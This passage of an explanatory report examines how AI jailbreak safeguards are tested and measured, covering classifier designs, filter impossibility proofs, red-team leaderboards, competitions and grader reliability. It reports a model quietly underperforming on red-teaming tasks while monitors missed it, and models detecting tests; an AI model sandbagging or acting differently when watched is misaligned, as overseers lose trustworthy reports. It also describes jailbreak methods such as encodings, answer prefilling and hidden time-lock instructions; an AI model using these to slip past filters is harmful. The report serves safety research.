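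For rare harms, having people check a sample of the flags is usually better. If reviewers read 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations in the example, they would find about nine harmful ones. That suggests about 95 among all the flagged conversations, and dividing by the recall of 95% gives an estimate of 100 harmful conversations in total, including those the classifier missed. The estimate could easily be off by a third because nine is a small number, but reviewers can make it without knowing the false-positive rate.

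They do need to know the recall, which is harder to measure on real traffic. The classifier missed only five harmful conversations among the nearly 10 million it passed, too few for a random sample of practical size to find. Developers therefore mostly measure recall on examples they wrote or collected. A recall of 95% on those examples may greatly overstate how often the classifier would catch an attacker who has found a new way to disguise harmful requests.

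### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than most developers have about theirs, including how well they withstood people paid to beat them. For the first test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. About 183 people took an active part. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

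None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Many of the best-scoring attempts scored well because of weaknesses in the automated grading. Some, for instance, produced very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One report seemed to show complete success, but only because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

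The version that withstood these attacks refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then built a second version, aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested it on attacks that software had assembled from known techniques. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

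The thousands of hours of human attack and the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals come from different systems, though people often cite them as if they described the same one. Nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking the version with the low refusal rate. The increase was also measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals.

These 2025 figures are all out of date. Testers later found two ways around classifiers of this design. They could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to answer in disguised language. The disguises made the model less useful to an attacker, since two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. But the size of the drop varied a lot, so a better disguise might lower the score much less.

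The replacement, which Anthropic published in January 2026, scores the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs. The paper defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
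|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

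The reduction in computation is very large and hard to dispute, but the gain in security is less certain. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would have turned up at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it had been as weak as the older design, the chance would still have been about 12%. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Even so, testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the newer designs. Paid participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

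Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the older design in the table, which the researchers rebuilt and tuned for the comparison, refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The drop from that rate is about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than either of the two intermediate designs. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It includes both correct flags and false alarms, but nearly all are probably false alarms because harmful requests are so rare.

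The 0.05% figure shouldn't be applied to Anthropic's newest models either. The company's current help page describes the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as intentionally broad and says cybersecurity users should expect frequent switches to a weaker model.

### What a text filter can't guarantee

Better training could presumably improve these numbers further, but two groups of theorists have concluded that it couldn't produce a filter that never fails, at least for filters that work from text alone.

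Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that judges answers by their meaning. They assume that the model can apply any reversible rewriting rule the user gives it, such as a cipher, and that the filter doesn't know which rules the user can reverse. Their proof is short:

1. Suppose the filter forbids some answer x and permits some answer y of similar length.
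2. There is a reversible rule that turns x into y.
3. A user who asked the model to apply this rule can turn y back into x, so for that user y contains everything that was forbidden in x.
4. The filter must therefore forbid y as well.
5. The same argument applies to every other permitted answer, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

The proof's standard is so strict that a pancake recipe counts as forbidden, because someone might have agreed on a secret code in which it means something else. Real attackers need an encoding rule that the model can follow accurately, and they usually don't know in advance which answers the filter will permit. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they point out that a model able to run programs can follow much more complicated rules. Their strict result also doesn't cover exchange classifiers, which might catch the user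 setting up the code.

Their second argument, which is harder to rebut, is that a user can split a harmful task across separate conversations. Each answer can then be harmless, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has nothing to detect. But the user has to know how the pieces fit together, which rules out many beginners.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, start from the fact that filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a piece of cryptography that is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of work to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to compute

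r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to square r over and over, t times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help.

The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random bits. The attacker then has a language model write an innocent-looking message, such as a question about yeast, using these bits in place of the usual randomness in its choice of words. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the message from a real question about yeast.

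The theorem proves only that this works on at least one possible model, not that it works on Claude or ChatGPT, which weren't built to search innocent-looking messages for hidden puzzles. In an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody used one to steal money. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

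A second theorem covers filters on a model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it assumes that working out whether an answer is harmful can take far longer than either has, as with a business plan whose damage only appears years later. A recipe for a weapon is usually easier to recognise as harmful.

Ball and colleagues also tried a much simpler version of the attack on two small public filters, using 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them as written and between 66% and 88% when the researchers encoded them with simple ciphers or similar schemes. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% as written, and the encodings made less difference. These are only input filters, and a prompt that gets past one may still fail to produce a useful answer. A developer could also block most encoded text, though this would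 block some legitimate requests from programmers and people working on puzzles. The experiment still supports the more general point that a small filter can miss harmful requests that a larger model can interpret.

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often a given filter will fail. A filter that forces attackers to spend 30 hours or lose half of the model's ability may still prevent a lot of harm.

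### Reading signals from inside the model

Neither set of proofs covers a classifier that reads the model's internal computations. If a model decodes a hidden request, the decoded version presumably has to appear somewhere in the numbers it computes, even if it never appears in the text. This is one reason to use a probe, a very simple classifier that takes those numbers as input.

Probes also add very little computation, because the model already produces the activations they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate small classifier. Anthropic's final system uses a probe as its first stage, which removed most of the computation the cascade required. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, for which the system combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's, giving them nearly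 equal weight.

Combining probes with text classifiers helps because they tend to make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, another study of probes, also found this. However, Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its text classifiers did. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run a probe, so a business that rents a model over the internet generally has to rely on filtering text. Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have this access too.

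## How adversarial tests are run and what they have found

Developers and outside groups attack AI systems themselves to learn how well a classifier would stop someone determined to get past it, because its recall on labelled examples doesn't show this. Their results depend heavily on what they decide beforehand: which attacker to imitate, what to ask for, how much access and money to allow, how to search for attacks, how to grade the answers, and when to stop.

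### Setting up a test

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran in the summer of 2026. The test covered the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

The threat model was a person with little skill and a small budget who combines tricks that others have published. FAR.AI left out attackers who keep adjusting a prompt in response to the target's answers, because doing so costs much more.

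For the forbidden tasks, the researchers assembled 360 requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half state no purpose but ask for technical details that have little legitimate use. The researchers included both kinds because an attacker can turn a request that is harmful only for its stated purpose into an ordinary question by deleting the purpose. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge often has industrial uses.

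The testers had roughly the same access as a paying customer. They sent messages through each company's API, the interface that software developers use, and couldn't see inside the models. FAR.AI didn't give the models any tools, so its results don't cover AI agents.

To search for attacks, the team collected 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings and ways of disguising text, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Trying all of these on every request for four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team narrowed them down in three rounds:

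1. For each model and area, they tried every combination on eight requests and kept those that worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried what was left on all 72 requests in the area. A combination that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

This shortcut discards few effective attacks. A jailbreak that works on three requests in four has about a 97% chance of passing the first round, compared with 11% for one that works on one in four.

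A small language model graded the answers. An attack counted as successful only if the answer helped the attacker, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 89% of them. Most of the grader's mistakes were successful attacks that it had marked as failures.

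FAR.AI stopped after trying all 1,500 combinations, regardless of how many worked. A team that wants to know how long it takes to break a system would stop at its first universal jailbreak, and a competition stops on its closing date. A report that testers found nothing is hard to interpret without the stopping rule, because they could have worked for an afternoon or a year.

### Experts, competitions and automated search

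Experience helped a lot in FAR.AI's tests. Of the 500 combinations its red-teamer chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks in at least one area against Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random combinations. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and just under 2%.

But the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had also found. Across the five areas for these two models, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search seems to be a good way to find a model's weak areas, but it greatly understates how often an expert's attacks in those areas succeed.

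Experts are also expensive and slow. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, note that manual testing is hard to repeat often, can be inconsistent and may overlook some kinds of attack. Software can try far more attacks and rerun them after every update. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the attack success rate may still differ from one session to the next, so testers should average several runs. One study they reviewed, of 100 AI products, concluded that human oversight was still indispensable.

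Open competitions bring in people companies wouldn't think to hire. Gray Swan, a security firm, has run 19 of them since September 2024 and paid out over $1 million in prizes. Participants attack models without knowing which company made them. The firm relaunched its contest in October 2026, focusing on AI agents and offering $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). However, organisers can't control who takes part or how hard they try, so a model might look more secure only because participants put less effort into attacking it.

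A language model can also do the attacking. Like a person, it can read each refusal and try something else, and it can keep doing so for as long as the test runs. But it may attack less effectively than it could, which would make the target look safer than it is. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

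### Old attacks and attackers who adapt

Testers can save a lot of effort by reusing attacks that worked in the past. The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry consortium, describes a benchmark that does this. Testers first grade a system on ordinary harmful requests, then apply widely known jailbreaks and measure how much worse it does. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap.

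A fixed list of attacks makes models easy to compare because every model faces the same attacks. But developers can train their models on published attacks or block those attacks. If a developer adds 500 known jailbreaks to a filter's training data and nearly all of them fail when rerun, the developer still doesn't know whether slightly altered versions would work.

Old lists therefore stop being informative. Stanford AIMS Lab's entry for *JailbreakBench* in a database of AI tests lists the collection as saturated, which generally means that too many models now get near-perfect scores for their scores to distinguish them. The cloud company Ubicloud ran stored attacks from the same collection on four recent models, and on three of them every attack failed.

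An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Against most of the 12, over 90% of the tuned attacks succeeded. Uesato and colleagues had found much the same with image classifiers in 2018.

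FAR.AI's test falls between these two approaches. Its researchers wrote their own versions of known techniques, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording in circulation, but they didn't adapt the attacks to the target's answers. They found no universal jailbreak, for hacking or anything else, in GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family. The AI Security Institute, whose experts could adapt their attacks and had inside help, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested the family against a weak attacker and the Institute tested it against a very strong one.

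Even letting the attacker reply to a refusal can change which models look safest. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report by the technology company Cisco, attacked 15 models both with single prompts and over several turns of conversation. These are some of their attack success rates:

| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
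| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

On single prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 performed almost equally, but over several turns GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often. Three Amazon models did better over several turns than on single prompts, which would be odd if the only difference were that the attacker gets more chances. The two tests may have asked for different things, which would also explain some of the gap between the other models' single-prompt and multi-turn results. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product would have.

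Switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its failure rate over several turns by 45 percentage points. Customers who use a product built on this model may have no way of knowing which mode it runs in.

### Hours of expert work

If a determined expert nearly always gets through, it is more useful to measure how much effort that takes. The AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time on the newer model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies gives times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, presumably for the same comparison.

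That is real progress, but seven hours is one working day. Whether it would stop an attacker depends on who the attacker is. A government could easily assign an expert for a day, while a novice working alone might never succeed. The novice could also wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak, which would take almost no time to use until the company blocked it.

By then, the institute had broken every system it had tested, and its 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 often took only hours. The 2026 tests give some reason to doubt that the 40-fold rise has repeated every six months since. They don't show that safeguards have stopped improving, because they concerned hacking and the testers had inside help.

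The safeguards also don't automatically get stronger as models become more capable. Davies found that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how hard models were to jailbreak. He attributes the improvement to engineering work that companies chose to do. The institute found that the strength of safeguards varied a lot by company and by type of harmful request, and those against biological misuse are among the strongest.

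FAR.AI's expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model did the same or worse.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI mainly measures how much money it costs to break a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its announcement of the results, reports that two of the four newest models "broke for under $300" and that the other two did not break. The table shows what the random and expert searches found, counting any jailbreak that was universal in at least one area.

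| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The two lower prices are simple averages, the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. That isn't quite what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also made a more careful estimate, which works roughly like this:

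**Cost** ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents and one candidate in 60 is a universal jailbreak. A sensible attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. If it passes, the attacker continues up to 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure that it meets the 75% standard. If one candidate in ten passes the first check, the average number of attempts per candidate is:

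8 + (0.1 × 95) = 17.5

The attacker then expects to pay 60 × 17.5 × $0.05, or about $53. An attacker who skipped the quick check and tested every candidate 103 times would pay about $309. The full formula also gives a higher price if the successful jailbreaks are all variations on one idea, because the attacker has to find that particular idea.

By this estimate, in the four areas other than biology, Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581, so the "under $300" figure for Gemini holds only for the simple average. The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models comes from the careful method, so comparing it with the simple averages exaggerates the gap. When all the models are measured the same way in those four areas, the two strongest cost at least 24 to 139 times as much to break as the other two.

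The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, and nobody found a jailbreak at that price. FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much, because even after 1,000 failures in a row, up to about 3 in 1,000 combinations could still work. An attacker with a better method might pay much less, and people had already found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June.

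Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, so the careful estimate of the cost of finding one is over $14,000 for all of them. This is encouraging, but the grader missed a third of the real successes in biology, so even a jailbreak that worked every time could have scored below 75%.

The prices also exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught. In the example above, the attacker sends about a thousand requests about weapons or hacking, which a company that monitors its accounts might well notice. Timm and colleagues accept that their figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend.

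Even so, usage records can't provide this kind of evidence. They contain only the attacks that people happened to try, so after a month with no successful attacks, the next success could still cost an attacker $50 or $50,000. They are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because each company has different users and counts different things. FAR.AI, by contrast, used the same requests, attacks and grader on every model.

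FAR.AI argues that when one model refuses a request, the person will try another, so everyone's safety largely depends on the widely available model with the weakest safeguards. This is persuasive if that model is capable enough to be dangerous. The test didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help a real attacker.

The group has also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a company must use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably gets harmful help with weapons or hacking. Every defence it calls for is publicly documented and already in use at other AI companies, so a developer whose model fails could have fixed the weaknesses. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the list, which include all adaptive attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require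 the standard when they buy AI systems.

### Breaks per attempt

A third measure is the share of attempts that succeed. Gray Swan ran its latest competition from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra as the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the easiest, with 11.4%.

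The competition's listed totals are 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. Only about a quarter of the participants achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each.

These percentages are easy to misread because Gray Swan counts each message from a participant as an attempt. If someone spends nine messages setting up an attack and succeeds with the tenth, that counts as one break in ten attempts, even though the attack worked. But a participant who has found a good method can presumably reuse it, which raises the rate. The 2.8% therefore depends on how participants attacked as well as on how well the models resisted. Comparisons between models in the same competition are more reliable, provided that the models attracted similar participants.

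Gray Swan also uses attacks from its competitions to benchmark new models. It keeps the benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them. Each score below, from November 2026, is the chance that a single attempt gets forbidden help.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

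The two companies rank in the same order as in FAR.AI's test of their earlier models. But here the biological safeguards failed slightly more often than the chemical ones, whereas FAR.AI found biology the best-defended area. The models and questions were different, so both results could be correct, but one test is not enough to conclude that biology is the best-defended area.

An attacker can usually try many times, so none of these figures is negligible. They also can't be converted into prices or hours. A 3% success rate could mean that every method works occasionally or that one method in thirty works every time. The second case is much worse because the attacker can keep using that method. FAR.AI's 75% rule is meant to identify such methods.

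### The same model with and without an attack

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking abilities. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot also planned to publish the weights, the files needed to run the model.

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro for FAR.AI and reported the results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests.

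A company that tested only direct requests would have concluded that the model was very safe. Usage records could give the same impression until someone used the attack. Once somebody has written the attack text, using it takes no skill, so a novice's success depends mainly on whether they have seen the text.

Even the 0.3% doesn't mean that Kimi refuses nearly everything dangerous. In the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), testers gave the model hacking tasks on simulated computer networks, and it refused none of them. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June. According to NIST, a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had also found that the safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits. Many steps in a cyberattack look like ordinary security work, so a model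 can refuse openly criminal requests and still do the tasks a criminal needs.

### Fixing what testers find

Testers can find a weakness before criminals do, which gives the company a chance to fix it first. FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted version of its leaderboard report before publishing, and left the working details out of the public one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. They want something like the decades-old system for reporting ordinary software flaws. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has first-hand experience of the reporting problem and an interest in seeing it solved.

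Such a system would do much less for open-weight models. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Moonshot, which published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, could train a more resistant successor, but anyone who kept the original files could still use the attack.

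## What a successful or failed attack proves

One harmful answer proves that a system can give harmful answers, but no number of failed attempts proves that it can't. A recorded success is still weaker evidence than this suggests, because it is only a grader's verdict on a piece of text. The grader may be wrong, and even a correct verdict doesn't show that anyone could do harm with the text.

### Graders that disagree

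*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the definition to their automated grader.

To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues had eight graders judge the same answers. They ran two attacks on two older Llama models from Meta, using 520 harmful requests, and one of them labelled the results of the weaker attack by hand. By those labels the two models were practically tied. Two of the graders, however, disagreed about which model was easier to break:

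| Judged by | Successful attacks on Llama 2 | Successful attacks on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 14 answers in which Llama 3 had helped with misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool read the answers without the requests and flagged 32 that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one grader that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

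Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two graders flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as a parody. The human labels can't settle such cases because they came from one person.

Still, all eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 hand-labelled answers, and all rated the other attack as far more effective. A large difference between two attacks will probably remain with a different grader, but a gap of about a point, like the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on Gray Swan's chemical-weapons questions, might disappear.

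Grading errors do more damage when the attacker gets many tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined an attack that sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any of the answers. If the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, an attack that never works would still have about a 63% chance of being recorded as a success after 10,000 tries. In one of the paper's comparisons, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but its rate was the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

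The title refers to four automated graders that were right only slightly more than half the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. That sample was unusually hard because people had labelled only answers that another automated grader had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The researchers' correction also removes false alarms without adding back the successful attacks that graders miss, and such misses were the more common mistake in FAR.AI's test.

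### Answer quality after a jailbreak

Even when a model complies, its answer may be worse than the one it would have given without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without asking for anything dangerous. They took questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, and made Llama models refuse to answer them. Then they jailbroke the models and checked the answers:

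**Jailbreak tax** = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls after a jailbreak. The accuracy after the jailbreak excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the model gives. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, but the worst cut it by 92%. A model that normally got 90% of the problems right would get about 7% right after that jailbreak, and a grader checking only for compliance might count every answer as a successful attack.

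Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with questions about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. The strongest automated attack got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

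Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that a developer shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model much less useful. This weakens one defence of the company's earlier classifiers, which was that the disguises needed to get past them had lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions by a third or more.

The questions were multiple-choice, and the reported result for each jailbreak was the best from ten ways of asking. A careful attacker would also look for the best way, but wouldn't have an answer key to identify it. The losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning, so they might be larger on a long project than on a multiple-choice test.

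### Novices in a laboratory

An accurate answer can still be useless to someone who lacks the laboratory skills to act on it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Neither group received training in laboratory methods, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

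Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference could be due to chance. Participants struggled most where they needed specific DNA sequences, which the models often got wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

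The finding of "no significant difference" is weak because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

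An analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers ran the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its finding still needs to be confirmed. Together, these findings suggest a modest benefit.

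The companies had switched off their safety classifiers for the trial, so participants could get help without having to bypass them. If that help made little difference, then many of the "successful" attacks on models of that period would presumably have done little for a novice either. The same can't be assumed of an attack on a current model, because models have become far more capable since the trial. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. A trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, might also gain more than a beginner. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

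### What a failed attack leaves open

When a red team fails to break a system, it shows only that those people, with their methods and budget, failed to break that version. Evaluators can use a run of failed attacks to calculate a statistical upper limit on how often attacks succeed, but the limit applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists seven kinds of attacker. They include people who tamper with a system's training data, corrupt the software it depends on, or work for the company that runs it. FAR.AI's test imitated only the simplest kind, someone who can send messages and read the replies.

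Tools also matter, because a jailbreak that makes a chatbot produce text could make an assistant with access to someone's email send messages. Language matters because safety training and filters may work less well outside English. Nikolić and colleagues used translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili as jailbreaks in their own right, so a team that tested only in English would leave out a known method.

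Test results can also become outdated when a developer trains the model further. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The attackers disguised each request in simple, ready-made ways and had up to ten tries. They succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of training, 67% after the second and 90% after the last. A tester who examined only the first copy would have badly underestimated how easy the finished model was to break.

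The paper mainly proposes measuring how much computation an attack takes. If one model fails on the first try and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten tries records a 100% failure rate for both. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead plot the attack's success rate across requests against the attacker's average computation, then find how much computation is needed to reach 50%. The table compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had extra safety training, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

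| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made disguises | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Another AI model rewrites the request | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Automated search using the target's internals | Not reached in ten steps | 189.0 |

A team that tried only the first two attacks would have concluded that the extra training made the model safer, but the training made the model easier to break with the third attack. "Not reached" is also a null result from only ten steps, and an eleventh might have changed it.

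Computation is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In another comparison, the third attack needed 20 times as much computation against a Qwen model 15 times as large, but mostly because a larger model takes more computation to run. If a company hosts the model, the attacker pays fees, spends time and risks a ban, so FAR.AI's dollar prices are probably a better measure. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested only small open models and didn't adapt their attacks to each defence, so a determined attacker might need less computation than they report.

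### Models that recognise a test

A null result can also mislead if the model behaved well only during the test. This can happen because of test awareness, when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

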